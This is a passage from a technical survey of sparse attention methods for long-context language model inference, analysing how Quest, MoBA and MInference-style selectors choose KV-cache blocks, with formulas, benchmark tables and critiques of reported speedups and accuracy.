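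Comparing scores with the bounds could reveal this kind of mistake. If the best true score among the entries read is at least as high as the bound of every unread block, no unread entry can beat it. In the example, the best score read is 0 and the bound of A is 4, so the check would fail. Quest doesn't run this check. It reads a fixed number of blocks, so its choice can be wrong even though the bound holds for each block.

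The summaries also discard information that no scoring formula could recover from them. If the keys of block B were (3, 3) and (−3, −3) instead, its extremes would stay the same, so Quest would give it the same score for every query. Yet for the query (1, 1), the block's best true score would be 6 instead of 0. Hwang (2026) proves in *LOCKS* that blocks with equal extremes always tie, and that the gap between their true scores can grow without limit.

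Real keys have far more dimensions, and the extreme value in each dimension may come from a different token. Larger blocks make the problem worse, because each added key can widen the box but never shrink it. *ClusterKV* (2024) proposes grouping similar tokens instead of neighbouring ones. It counted how many of the tokens with the highest attention weights each method found in a 32,000-token sample from a set of questions about stories, and Quest found fewer than the new method at every budget. The sample was a single text, but the result is consistent with the geometry of the boxes.

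Xiao, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *OasisKV*, rewrite the score in a way that makes the source of the error easier to see. If c is the centre of the box and r is half its width in each dimension, then

$$s_j(q) = q \cdot c_j + \sum_i |q_i|\, r_{j,i}$$

For block A the two parts are 2 and 2, and for block B they are 0 and 6, so B scores higher only because its keys are spread out. Xiao, Niu and colleagues tried different weights for the spread term on Qwen3-8B, reading 128 blocks per head, and averaged the accuracy over three sets of reasoning questions and one of long documents. Quest's full weight gave 52.6%, half the weight gave 53.3% and no weight gave 52.5%. Subtracting the full term lowered accuracy to 30.3%. The upper bound therefore isn't the best ranking, but the difference was small at this budget on these four sets, none of which was a needle test.

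### How much of the cache a step reads

The summaries cost memory traffic too, because the head reads all of them at every step. Suppose a key or a value takes w bytes, the text has L tokens, each block has S entries and the head reads K blocks. The full cache then takes 2wL bytes. There are L/S blocks with two summary vectors each, which adds up to 2wL/S bytes. The chosen blocks take 2wKS bytes. Dividing the sum of these by the full cache gives the fraction read:

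$$\frac{2wL/S + 2wKS}{2wL} = \frac{1}{S} + \frac{K}{L/S}$$

The second term is the number of blocks read divided by the total number of blocks. A context of 64K tokens has 4,096 blocks of 16 tokens. With a budget of 4K tokens, or 256 blocks, the fraction is 1/16 + 256/4,096 = 1/8, which matches the eightfold saving in the paper. The paper's text has "4K pages" here, but that would be every block in the cache, and reading them all along with their summaries would take 17/16 of the full traffic.

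Quest reads a summary of every block at each step. With blocks of 16 tokens, these summaries are 1/16 the size of the cache, so Quest can't reduce the data read by more than a factor of 16, however small the budget. For Llama-7B at 32K tokens with a budget of 2,048 tokens, each step reads 1 GB of summaries and 1 GB of chosen entries.

As the text grows, Quest eventually reads more data from the summaries than from the entries it selects. At 128K tokens and a budget of 4,096, the summaries take up as much memory as 8,192 entries, twice what attention reads. *LServe* (2025), which describes a serving system that builds on Quest, reports timings in the same proportion: 0.24 milliseconds for choosing blocks and 0.12 for attention. Blocks of 64 tokens would make the summaries four times smaller. But in *LServe*'s needle tests, accuracy dropped as the blocks grew, because the same token budget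 covers fewer blocks and each summary is less precise.

The formula also assumes that every query head has its own keys and values. In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share one set. If each of the four picks its own blocks, as in Hwang's adaptation of Quest, the processor may have to read up to four times the budget. At 32K tokens and a budget of 2,048, it then reads between 1/8 and 5/16 of the cache, which reduces reading by a factor of 3.2 to 8. *OasisKV* avoids the extra reading by adding up the scores of the heads that share keys and choosing one set of blocks for all of them, but it may then leave out a block that only one head needs.

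Quest keeps the full cache, so it frees no memory. Tang and colleagues accept this in exchange for accuracy and less memory traffic. The summaries make the cache 1/16 larger than an ordinary one.

### The speedups of 2024

Quest selects from the cache in every layer except the first two, which read all of it. Tang and colleagues made this exception after measuring how many tokens each layer of LongChat-7B could drop before the model's perplexity on a collection of books rose by 0.01. The first two layers could drop less than 10%, and the other layers more than 90%. Tang and colleagues also let the methods they compared with Quest read the whole cache in those two layers.

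At 32K tokens, the KV cache of Llama-7B takes up 16 GB across 32 layers. Quest reads two of those layers in full, which is 1 GB, and an eighth of the other 15 GB, or about 1.9 GB. The total is 2.9 GB, which is 5.6 times less than the full cache, instead of 8 times less if Quest read an eighth of every layer.

On an RTX 4090, at 32K tokens and with a budget of 2,048, Quest made attention within a single layer 7.03 times faster than FlashInfer, a library of fast attention routines that reads the full cache. This is close to the 8-fold speedup the formula predicts. Picking the top blocks took only 5 to 10 microseconds.

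The gain for a whole decoding step was smaller, because the processor still has to read the model's weights. In their conference slides, Tang and colleagues give the average time per generated token in milliseconds, for one request at a time and a budget of 2,048 tokens:

| Prompt length | Weights | Full cache | Quest | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 16-bit | 21.6 | 18.6 | 1.16 |
| 16K | 16-bit | 26.6 | 19.4 | 1.37 |
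| 32K | 16-bit | 36.8 | 21.2 | 1.74 |
| 8K | 4-bit | 14.4 | 11.1 | 1.30 |
| 16K | 4-bit | 19.4 | 11.6 | 1.67 |
| 32K | 4-bit | 29.6 | 13.3 | 2.23 |

The speedup of 1.74 is about what one would expect, since cache reads take 53% of a step and making them seven times faster would speed up the whole step by 1.8 times. The paper's headline figure of 2.23 comes from a model with 4-bit weights, which take less time to read, so cache reads take up a larger share of each step and Quest can save more of it. The full-cache baseline also used 4-bit weights, so the comparison is fair, but the gain depends on compressing the weights as well as on Quest. The abstract on the preprint's listing page swaps 2.23 with the sevenfold figure and so reports a sevenfold cut in total latency, which none of the measurements support.

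Tang and colleagues call the 2.23 an end-to-end speedup, but it covers decoding only, the one phase that Quest speeds up.

### Books and documents

In the 2024 accuracy tests, the model read the document with full attention. Tang and colleagues then fed it the question one token at a time, as if the model were generating the question, so every method had to work within its budget from the question's first word.

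On 100 books, with a budget of 4,096 tokens for texts of up to 32K, Quest's perplexity stayed very close to that of the full cache. Tang and colleagues point out that a model can do well on this test by attending mostly to recent tokens. On six LongBench tasks, LongChat-7B using Quest with 1,024 tokens per head scored about as well as with its full cache, and Quest beat H2O, TOVA and StreamingLLM at every budget. According to the slides, the smallest budget at which Quest lost nothing was 512 or 1,024 tokens on five of the tasks. On NarrativeQA, where the prompts averaged about 24,000 tokens, Quest needed about 5,000 tokens and TOVA about 14,000.

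Newer tests support these results for documents of moderate length. Hwang ran 14 LongBench tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts averaging about 11,000 tokens. The model scored 47.0 with its full cache, 46.5 with Quest at a nominal budget of 1,024 tokens, and 31.6 with Quest at 64 tokens. Quest may have read up to four times those budgets.

The loss is much larger on longer and harder material. In *UNIQUE*, Deng, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested Ministral-3-8B, a model released in December 2025, on LongBench-Pro, a newer collection with inputs of up to 256K tokens. The full cache scored 37.70. Quest scored 30.63 with 2,048 tokens and 21.72 with 512. H2O, which Quest had consistently beaten in 2024, scored 33.02 and 29.04 with the same budgets. On this benchmark, Quest's wrong choices lowered the score more than H2O's deletions did, even though Quest still had every entry in memory.

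### One passkey in meaningless text

Quest's best-known result is a needle test called passkey retrieval, in which the hidden fact is a short number in a long run of filler. Tang and colleagues used LongChat-7B for texts of 10,000 tokens and Yarn-Llama-2-7B, a model that accepts 128K, for texts of 100,000. They placed the passkey at different depths and gave every method the same budgets:

| Text length | Budget (tokens) | Quest | H2O | TOVA | StreamingLLM |
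|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10K | 32 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 10K | 64 | 99% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10K | 128 | 99% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10K | 256 | 99% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 10K | 512 | 100% | 3% | 8% | 5% |
| 100K | 256 | 88% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 100K | 512 | 92% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 100K | 1,024 | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 100K | 2,048 | 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 100K | 4,096 | 100% | 4% | 10% | 4% |

The other three methods fail almost completely because they discard tokens before the question identifies the passkey. An eviction method has to fit the text into its budget by the time the model starts on the question. Nothing before the question points to the passkey, and neither do the first words of a question such as "What is the pass key?", so none of the three rules is particularly likely to keep it. By the time the model reaches the words "pass key", the number is usually gone. H2O had a further disadvantage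 at 100K because Tang and colleagues processed the long text with FlashAttention, which doesn't output attention weights, so H2O's totals began only with the question.

The test is therefore mainly evidence that keeping the whole cache helps when the question comes in a later prompt than the text, as in a conversation. It is weaker evidence for a single prompt that already contains the question. The comparison did not include SnapKV, which deletes cache entries only after the model has read the question.

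Tang and colleagues describe the budgets that gave near-perfect accuracy, 64 tokens at 10K and 1,024 at 100K, as about 1% of the text, but the processor reads more than that. At 100K tokens, the two layers read in full make up about 6% of the cache and the summaries in the other layers nearly another 6%, so a budget of 1,024 means reading about 13%. The longer text also needed a much larger budget. At 10K, four of 625 blocks were enough for 99% accuracy, while at 100K, 16 of about 6,250 blocks gave only 88%. With more blocks, there are more chances for one with widely spread keys to outrank the right one, although the two lengths were tested on different models, which could also explain part of the gap.

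The passkey test is easy. The filler is a few plain sentences about green grass and blue sky, repeated many times. *LLM Maybe LongLM* (2024) notes that the sentence with the passkey looks very different from the text around it, and that almost all language models can find it within their normal context length, even without instruction training. A common version of the prompt, which *StateX* (2025) reproduces, gives the number twice and includes an instruction to remember it. *LongHeads* (2024) describes the number as five random digits, and reports 100% accuracy at 128K tokens for a training-free method that reads only 2,000 tokens at a time. *TransformerFAM* (2024) calls the task a "smoke test", a quick check that information gets through at all.

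These features also suit a block selector. The repeated filler produces thousands of blocks with nearly the same few words, so the competing blocks vary little. No other number in the text resembles the passkey. Its five digits usually fit in one 16-token block, so selecting that block retrieves the whole answer.

Hwang's tests on Llama 3.1 8B show how much the difficulty depends on the text and the length of the answer. They include three RULER tasks at 32K tokens: S-1 (a number in repeated filler, much like the passkey test), S-2 (a number in essays) and S-3 (a UUID in essays). The model scored 100% on all three with its full cache. It also scored 100% at every budget in the table with an ideal selector, which reads every key and ranks the blocks by their true share of the attention.

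| Budget (tokens) | Quest, S-1 | Quest, S-2 | Quest, S-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| 128 | 100% | 92% | 28% |
| 256 | 100% | 92% | 44% |
| 512 | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 98% | 86% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 96% | 90% |

With a budget of 64 tokens, Quest looks perfect on the test that resembles the original experiment, but it never returned a UUID correctly. The ranking failed, as it has to put the right block above the cutoff at every step of copying the UUID. The budget was large enough, because the ideal selector succeeded with four blocks, two of which it always used for the beginning and end of the text. Quest could read up to four times as many tokens, since each query head chose its own blocks.

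Prompt length also matters. In 4,000-token prompts, Wei and Gulcehre found Quest close to perfect on single-needle tasks and clearly weaker when the prompt contained many similar needles.

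## MoBA: choosing blocks by their average key

MoBA mainly speeds up prefill, while Quest speeds up decoding. In *MoBA*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) presented the method as a way to train and run models on texts of up to a million tokens. Several of them work at Moonshot AI, and they report that the company's Kimi chatbot already uses MoBA for long requests.

Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA) is named after mixture of experts, in which a network sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. MoBA sends each query to a few blocks of the cache. It summarises each block with one vector, while Quest uses two. Its blocks typically hold 512 to 4,096 tokens, compared with 16 in Quest.

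### How a query picks its blocks

MoBA cuts the text into blocks of B consecutive tokens. Each head then does the following for each query q:

1. It averages the keys of every block.
2. It scores each earlier block by the inner product of the query with that average.
3. It takes the block that contains the query's own token, whatever its score, and the highest-scoring earlier blocks, up to K blocks in total.
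4. It runs ordinary attention over the original keys and values in those blocks.

The average key of block j and the block's score are

$$\bar{k}_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{block } j} k_i, \qquad s_j = q \cdot \bar{k}_j$$

Two rules stop a token from using information about later tokens, which a language model must not see when it learns to predict them. Blocks that start after the query get a score of minus infinity, so the head never picks them. The head always reads the query's own block without scoring it, because the block's average key includes tokens after the query and a score based on it would leak information about them. Within that block, the head masks the later tokens.

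With blocks of 512 tokens and K = 3, token 5,000 is in the tenth block, which starts at token 4,609. For that token's query, the head reads the 392 tokens from the start of the block through token 5,000, then selects two of the nine earlier blocks and reads those too, for a total of 1,416 tokens. A query in one of the first K blocks reads everything before it, so selection begins only when the text is longer than K blocks.

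Neighbouring queries often pick different blocks, so processing them in order would mean fetching the same block many times. Instead, Lu and colleagues' code gathers all the queries that picked a given block and computes their attention together. For each query, it computes a weighted sum of the block's values and the sum of the weights. It then adds up both over the query's chosen blocks and divides the total weighted sum by the total weight. This gives exactly the same result as computing attention over all the chosen entries at once.

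### What an average hides

A block's score is the average of the true scores of its keys, because the inner product can be taken before or after averaging:

$$q \cdot \bar{k}_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{block } j} q \cdot k_i$$

Softmax gives most of the weight to the highest individual scores, so a block can matter a great deal because of one key while its average is low. Take the query (1, 1) and two blocks of two keys each, where (2, 2) is the key of the answer:

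| Block | Keys | True scores | Average key | MoBA's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (2, 2) and (−3, −3) | 4 and −6 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −1 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) twice | 1 and 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

If the head can pick only one of these blocks, it picks D and misses the answer in C. If it attended to all four keys, (2, 2) would get 81% of the attention, with the scores divided by the square root of 2. Quest's minimum and maximum would give C a score of 4 and D a score of 1, so Quest would pick the right block. But in the example where Quest failed, the averages rank the blocks correctly.

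Choosing by average key usually works worse in models not trained for either rule. Rossi (2026), in *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention*, hid several keyed numbers in 32,000-token prompts and asked for one of them. Each choice consisted of 33 blocks of 64 tokens, or about 2,100 tokens. To save time, Rossi made one choice for each group of 64 neighbouring queries, which MoBA doesn't do. The table gives the share of correct answers.

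| Model | Full attention | Average key | Minimum and maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 51% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 100% | 28% | 94% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 96% | 29% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100% | 94% | 85% |

Rossi attributes the reversal in the last row to QK-Norm, a step in Qwen3.6 that brings queries and keys to a common scale. This is plausible, since a common scale would keep a few unusually large keys from stretching a block's extremes. But Qwen3.6 also differs from the other models by using ordinary attention in only 10 of its 40 layers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes.

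### A method for training, and its own results

Lu and colleagues designed MoBA to be part of a model's training. In the notes accompanying the *MoBA* code, Moonshot AI's developers state that existing models need further training to benefit from it, and that it is "not a drop-in sparse attention solution". The selection rule has no trainable parameters, since it uses only queries and keys that the model already computes. Training probably helps by changing those queries and keys so that a block's average key is a better guide to whether the block is relevant to the query.

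Lu and colleagues started their main experiment from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They extended its context from 128K to a million tokens in stages, then switched MoBA on and trained for another 100 billion tokens. They used blocks of 4,096 tokens and K = 12, so a query could read up to 49,152 tokens. The last three of the 32 layers kept full attention. They trained a second model similarly, but with full attention throughout. In all the tests, the MoBA model used MoBA only to read the prompt and generated its answers with full attention, because this performed better.

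On RULER at 128K tokens, the MoBA model scored 0.7818, almost the same as the full-attention model's 0.7849. But this did not test the selector hard, because sparsity was only 62.5%. A query at the end of the prompt still read three eighths of the text, far more than a budget of 1/16 would allow. Queries in the first 12 blocks read everything before them, so over the whole prompt a MoBA layer computed about 59% of the query-key pairs that full attention computes.

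Full attention during generation matters even more for exact facts, because once the model starts writing a number, its heads can read every entry in the cache and the selector can't drop a digit halfway through. MoBA's choices affect only the first token of the answer and the keys and values stored while reading the prompt. The RULER result is good evidence that a trained model can read a prompt with MoBA and still store what it needs, but it doesn't show that MoBA can find each digit of a long string while the model copies it.

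Most of the other tests involved no selection because the texts fit within the block budget. LongBench, where the two models scored 0.4828 and 0.4821, used texts of up to 32K tokens, or eight blocks, and the budget was twelve. The questions on mathematics, code and general knowledge were also short enough to fit. These scores show that training with MoBA didn't harm the model's general ability.

At a million tokens, the budget covers under 5% of the text. Lu and colleagues ran the traditional needle test, hiding a single fact at different depths in texts of up to 1,024,000 tokens. Like the passkey test, it is easy. They present the scores as a heat map and call them "satisfactory", but don't show the full-attention model's scores for comparison.

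At a million tokens, MoBA's attention layer ran up to 6.5 times as fast as FlashAttention during prefill, excluding the rest of the network. MoBA computes only about 9% of the query-key pairs at this length, which would suggest an 11-fold gain, so sorting queries by block and merging the partial results probably used up a good part of the time saved. In a test of speed alone, Lu and colleagues also timed texts of up to 10 million tokens and measured a 16-fold gain at the longest. They kept 64 blocks at every length, so at 10 million tokens each average key represented more than 150,000 tokens.

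Smaller experiments show why the recipe keeps some full attention. Lu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 32K-token texts, using blocks of 2,048 tokens and K = 3. Trained with MoBA alone, it predicted the later parts of the texts worse than a model with full attention. When they switched to full attention for the last tenth of the training, the difference almost disappeared. MoBA also sometimes did worse when they fine-tuned models on instructions and answers, and giving the last few layers full attention reduced the error markedly. They suspect the selector gets too little feedback in fine-tuning, which normally counts only errors in the answer, not the prompt.

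Later studies have applied MoBA's rule to already trained models anyway, with large losses in accuracy on long prompts. In *Accelerating Mixture of Block Attention* (Shi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B's average RULER score at 128K tokens fell from 83% with full attention to 46% with a budget of 16 blocks of 128 tokens.

### Signal and noise in a block's average

Lu and colleagues noticed that smaller blocks improve predictions. They let a model read a quarter of a 32K-token text, in selections ranging from 2 of 8 large blocks to 32 of 128 small ones, and the largest blocks gave the worst predictions. *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (Xiao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation.

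Suppose a query needs one particular key, the signal, and all other keys are noise. Let Δμ be how much larger the query's expected inner product is with the signal key than with a noise key. MoBA scores a block by the query's inner product with the average of its B keys, so the block containing the signal has an expected score only Δμ/B higher than a block of noise.

The scores also vary by chance. For vectors of length 1 that point in random directions in d dimensions, an inner product has a variance of about 1/d. The average of B independent products has a variance of 1/(dB), and the difference D between the scores of two blocks has twice that:

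$$E[D] = \frac{\Delta\mu}{B}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(D) \approx \frac{2}{dB}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the expected difference divided by its standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\Delta\mu / B}{\sqrt{2/(dB)}} = \Delta\mu\sqrt{\frac{d}{2B}}$$

If D follows a normal distribution, the probability that one given irrelevant block outranks the right one is

$$p = \Phi(-\mathrm{SNR})$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Larger blocks do worse because the signal shrinks in proportion to B while the noise shrinks only in proportion to its square root. Halving the block size raises the SNR by a factor of about 1.4.

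The table applies the formula to a text of 4,096 tokens, with d = 64 and Δμ = 1. This Δμ is generous because, for vectors of length 1, it means the query and the signal key are identical and the noise averages to zero.

| Block size | Irrelevant blocks | SNR | Chance that one outranks the right block | Expected number that do | Tokens in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 7 | 0.25 | 40% | 3 | 1,440 |
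| 128 | 31 | 0.50 | 31% | 10 | 1,220 |
| 64 | 63 | 0.71 | 24% | 15 | 970 |
| 16 | 255 | 1.41 | 8% | 20 | 320 |

With smaller blocks, more blocks outrank the right one, but they contain far fewer tokens, so the head can read them and still reach the right block within its budget. For reliable retrieval, Xiao and colleagues require p to be smaller than K/n, where n is the number of blocks. With a budget of 1/16, this requires an SNR above 1.53, which limits blocks to 13 tokens when d = 64 and Δμ = 1.

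Results vary widely around the averages in the table, because every comparison involves the same right block. When its score is high, it beats nearly all the others. Under the same assumptions, a budget of 256 tokens would include the right block about 28% of the time with blocks of 64 and about 67% of the time with blocks of 16. Even 67% is poor for copying a long string.

Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic:

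- It treats the products of neighbouring keys with the query as independent, while neighbouring tokens in real text are often related.
- It assumes random directions and equal lengths, and real keys can share a direction or differ greatly in size.
- It relies on averages being close to normally distributed, which is doubtful for small blocks.
- It assumes that every irrelevant block has the same expected score, so it has no place for a decoy, such as a sentence with a similar key and a different number.

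The first assumption can be relaxed. If m keys in the right block respond to the query, and the other m − 1 have an expected product of μ_cluster compared with μ_noise for irrelevant keys, the model replaces Δμ with

$$\Delta\mu_{\text{eff}} = \Delta\mu + (m-1)(\mu_{\text{cluster}} - \mu_{\text{noise}})$$

Without this extension, the formula gives an SNR of at most 0.125 for Llama 3.1 8B, where d is 128, with blocks of 4,096 tokens. Even at that maximum, each irrelevant block would outrank the right one 45% of the time, which is little better than choosing at random. The trained MoBA model nevertheless retrieved facts about as well as with full attention. Either many keys in the right block respond to the query after training, or full attention in three layers and during generation makes up for poor choices. The published tests aren't enough to determine which.

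### Smaller blocks in trained models

To test the formula, Xiao and colleagues trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with texts of 8K tokens. In every second layer, a token could read only the last 256 tokens. The other layers used either full attention or MoBA. All MoBA versions had a nominal budget of 1,024 tokens, made up of 2 blocks of 512, 4 of 256 or 8 of 128, and d was 64 throughout. They then ran the three single-needle RULER tasks, with 1,000 prompts each. These are the results for the models with 340 million weights, on prompts of 8K tokens unless the heading gives another length:

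| Attention | S-1 (number in filler) | S-2 (number in essays) | S-3 (UUID in essays), 4K | S-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 99% | 78% | 69% |
| MoBA, blocks of 512 | 86% | 41% | 63% | 30% |
| MoBA, blocks of 256 | 100% | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| MoBA, blocks of 128 | 100% | 92% | 52% | 25% |

On the two tasks with short numbers, accuracy rises as the blocks shrink, as the formula predicts. But on the UUID task, reducing the block size from 512 to 256 cut accuracy from 63% to 37% at 4K tokens and from 30% to 14% at 8K. Blocks of 128 recovered part of the loss but were still less accurate than the largest blocks at both lengths. Xiao and colleagues write that the trend holds across all benchmarks, but their own table contradicts this. Their LongBench averages don't rise steadily either, at 12.4 for blocks of 512, 13.2 for 256 and 12.5 for 128.

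They don't explain the UUID result. One possible cause is that a small block is more likely to split the needle sentence, so the model has to find two blocks instead of one while it copies. But if that were the only cause, blocks of 128 should have done worse than blocks of 256. Differences between training runs could also be a cause, because the table has only one model for each setting. With 1,000 prompts per score, a 26-point gap is too large to come from chance in the choice of prompts.

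Averaged over lengths from 4K to 64K, MoBA with blocks of 128 scored 56.0% and full attention 42.0%. Almost all of MoBA's advantage comes from prompts longer than the 8K tokens the models trained on. At 32K, the model with full attention found nothing on any of the three tasks, while MoBA found every number hidden in filler. Xiao and colleagues think full attention spreads its weight too thinly over a long text. This may be right, but the result is about models working beyond their training length. At 4K and 8K, full attention did better on UUIDs than MoBA did with any of the three block sizes, and at 32K neither kind of model could copy one.

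### Key convolution

Xiao and colleagues improved retrieval further by letting each key carry some of the content of the keys just before it. This raises the number of responsive keys, m, in the block that holds the answer. Before MoBA computes the averages, a small filter replaces the key at position t with

$$k'_t = k_t + \mathrm{SiLU}\left(\sum_{\ell=0}^{W-1} w_\ell \odot k_{t-\ell}\right)$$

W is the filter's width, 3 or 5 tokens. Each w is a vector of trained weights, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and suppresses negative ones. The filter never uses later tokens, so no key contains information about them. Its output is added to the original key, which keeps the original content.

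Suppose the signal in one key spreads to the next four keys, each of which matches the query half as well as the first. Then Δμ_eff rises from 1 to 3. With 64-token blocks in the 4,096-token example, the SNR rises from 0.71 to 2.12, and the expected number of irrelevant blocks that outrank the right one falls from 15 to about 1.

The trained models gained most on the hardest task, copying UUIDs. With blocks of 128 and a filter of width 5, the 340-million-weight model copied 95% of UUIDs correctly at 4K tokens and 67% at 8K, up from 52% and 25% without a filter. The 8K result almost equals full attention. With a filter of width 3, accuracy was 57% at 4K and 22% at 8K. The one-billion-weight model's accuracy at 8K was 67% without a filter, 78% with width 3 and 84% with width 5, compared with 92% for full attention. The filter's weights have to be learned, so it can't be added to a finished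 model without training.

### Why finished models differ from the formula

Xiao and colleagues gave their MoBA layers no encoding of position. In models with RoPE, averaging the rotated keys causes a loss that the formula leaves out. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism*, describe the cause. RoPE turns each pair of dimensions by an angle proportional to the token's position, and some pairs turn much faster than others. Within one block, a fast pair can turn full circle several times, so its values point in all directions and cancel out in the average. If a pair turns by θ per token and its content stays roughly constant within the block, the fraction of its size that survives averaging is

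$$\lambda = \frac{1}{B}\left|\frac{\sin(B\theta/2)}{\sin(\theta/2)}\right|$$

For Qwen3, whose keys have 128 dimensions, the formula predicts that averaging over blocks of 128 tokens nearly erases the first 28 or so dimensions. With MoBA's blocks of 4,096 tokens, it would nearly erase about 60. Wang and colleagues confirmed the effect on queries in Qwen3-8B. When they averaged over blocks, the typical size of a value in the fastest dimensions dropped from about 1.0 to about 0.1. The lost dimensions encode exact distances between tokens, so a block's average mostly reflects what its tokens are about. Wang and colleagues' method, Prism, scores the fast and slow dimensions separately and reads the blocks that rank high on either score.

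Shi and colleagues tested block size directly in models that were already trained. They compared blocks of 8 tokens with blocks of 128 in Qwen3-4B and an internal model with 30 billion weights, using RULER prompts of 64K and 128K tokens. The models read the same number of tokens on average with either block size. The smaller blocks raised the overall score by 3 to 8 points and the score on needle tasks by 2 to 5 points.

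Smaller blocks help, as the formula predicts, but by far less than it gives for a perfect match (Δμ = 1). With d = 128 and a 64K prompt, blocks of 128 tokens would put about 120 irrelevant blocks ahead of the right one, when only 16 can be selected. Blocks of 8 would put about 19 ahead, when roughly 250 can be selected, so retrieval should be close to perfect. The real match between queries and keys must be much weaker than Δμ = 1, or the other assumptions fail badly, or both.

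Small blocks are also slower. In the same test, blocks of 8 took 2.3 to 2.5 times as long as blocks of 128, and Shi and colleagues kept 128 as their default.

*Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui, 2026) goes in the opposite direction, with blocks of about 2,048 tokens. For each prompt, the method groups similar keys from anywhere in the text, rather than cutting the text into consecutive pieces, and each query picks groups by their average key. This makes m large in the formula, because a group whose average matches the query contains many keys that do. Large groups are quick to score, which leaves time to read more tokens. Each query reads about 1/16 of the prompt, plus a recent stretch.

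The tests used finished Qwen3.5 models, in which only a quarter of the layers use full attention. On five of the harder RULER tasks, the 35-billion-parameter model scored 84.5% at 256K tokens, compared with 85.7% for full attention. At a million tokens it scored 73.9% against 73.2%, and it processed the prompt in 57 seconds instead of 174. A 4-billion-parameter model dropped from 63.2% to 55.2% at a million tokens, mostly on tasks with many competing needles. A block selector's accuracy therefore depends on a block's contents as well as its size.

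### Making small blocks fast

The original MoBA code was too slow for the block sizes that Xiao and colleagues recommend. With 128-token blocks and a 64K-token prompt, choosing blocks, sorting the queries and merging the results took more than 70% of the time of a forward pass (the computation that produces the output). The code also stored a score for every query-block pair, and ran out of memory at 128K tokens.

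Xiao and colleagues wrote FlashMoBA, a replacement that runs directly on NVIDIA GPUs. It computes the scores in small tiles in fast on-chip memory and keeps only a running list of each query's best blocks, so it never writes out the full table of scores. It then lists the queries that picked each block, loads those queries together into on-chip memory, and computes their attention as one dense computation, which GPUs handle efficiently.

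At 64K tokens, a forward pass took 49 milliseconds with FlashMoBA and 99 with FlashAttention-2, which reads everything. Counting the work of training as well, FlashMoBA was 7.4 times faster than the original MoBA code at this length and used about a sixth of the memory. The headline speedup of 14.7 times over FlashAttention-2 comes from much longer texts, where the fixed budget of 8 blocks of 128 tokens was less than 1% of the text. The published accuracy tests end at 64K tokens, so they don't cover these longer texts.

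Even with faster code, every query must still score every earlier block. *Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity* (2026) points out that this work grows with the square of the text length, divided by the block size. In a million-token prompt with blocks of 128, a query scores about 4,100 earlier blocks on average but reads only 2,048 entries if its budget is 16 blocks, so choosing takes more comparisons than reading. The paper proposes a hierarchy of blocks, in which the search scores a few large blocks and looks inside only the highest-scoring ones. At the lowest level, it scores small blocks by their original keys instead of an average.

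In November 2026, Shi and colleagues at Tencent published LightningMoBA, which keeps FlashMoBA's block scores but runs faster. FlashMoBA divides the work by stretches of neighbouring queries, so the processor reloads a block for each stretch that needs it. LightningMoBA gives each block to one task, together with all the queries that picked it, and splits the task only if it has more than 4,096 queries. With identical choices of blocks, this cut the time of the attention step on Qwen3-4B by 19% at 32K tokens and 34% at 128K.

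LightningMoBA also drops the fixed budget. A query keeps every block whose score is within a set margin of its best earlier block, so the number of blocks varies by query. Shi and colleagues set the margin so that queries read 16 blocks on average, as in FlashMoBA, and ran the whole RULER suite on five finished models. The complete runs, including generation with full attention, were 1.20 to 1.60 times faster. The average RULER score rose from 74.4 to 75.3, but at 64K tokens it dropped on all five models, by 1.4 to 5.7 points. Most of the speedup came from the reorganised work. When both rules ran on the same code, the margin rule was slower than a fixed 16 blocks in four of six comparisons and was clearly faster only with larger budgets.

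Block selection is not worthwhile on short prompts. On Qwen3-4B at 32K tokens, one attention pass took 15.8 milliseconds with LightningMoBA and 13.0 with FlashAttention-3, the successor to the version that Xiao and colleagues compared with. At 128K tokens, LightningMoBA took 83 milliseconds and FlashAttention-3 took 213.

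## MInference: choosing while the prompt is read, without retraining

MoBA works well mainly in models trained to use it. MInference, published in 2024, speeds up prefill in already trained models, and several later methods build on it. All of these methods have to limit the computation spent choosing what to read, because every prompt token is a query during prefill, while a decoding step has only one query per head.

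### What choosing costs

The table counts the scores one head computes for a prompt of 65,536 tokens (64K) under different ways of choosing. Each query is compared only with what comes before it.

| What the selector compares | Scores per head | Share of full attention |
|---|---|---|
| every token with every token | 2.1 billion | all |
| every token with every block of 16 | 134 million | 1/16 |
| every block of 16 with every block of 16 | 8.4 million | 1/256 |
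| the last 64 tokens with every token | 4.2 million | 1/512 |

Comparing every token with every token is already full attention. Quest's score needs two products per block, so scoring blocks of 16 tokens would take 2/16 of the computation of full attention. With a budget of 1/16, that is twice as much as the attention that follows, and the two together would take 3/16. The processor would also have to fetch a different set of blocks for every query.

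When blocks of keys are large, as MoBA's are, each query can choose its own blocks during prefill. This is an exception to Nawrot and colleagues' conclusion that a prefill method must pick either single tokens that all queries share or blocks of keys for whole blocks of queries. Kobayashi and colleagues let every query choose among groups of about 2,048 keys, which takes only about 2 million scores at 64K tokens. On a 512K-token prompt, their method made prefill for the whole model 2.3 to 2.4 times faster, including the time spent grouping and choosing.

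### Vertical-Slash and Block-Sparse

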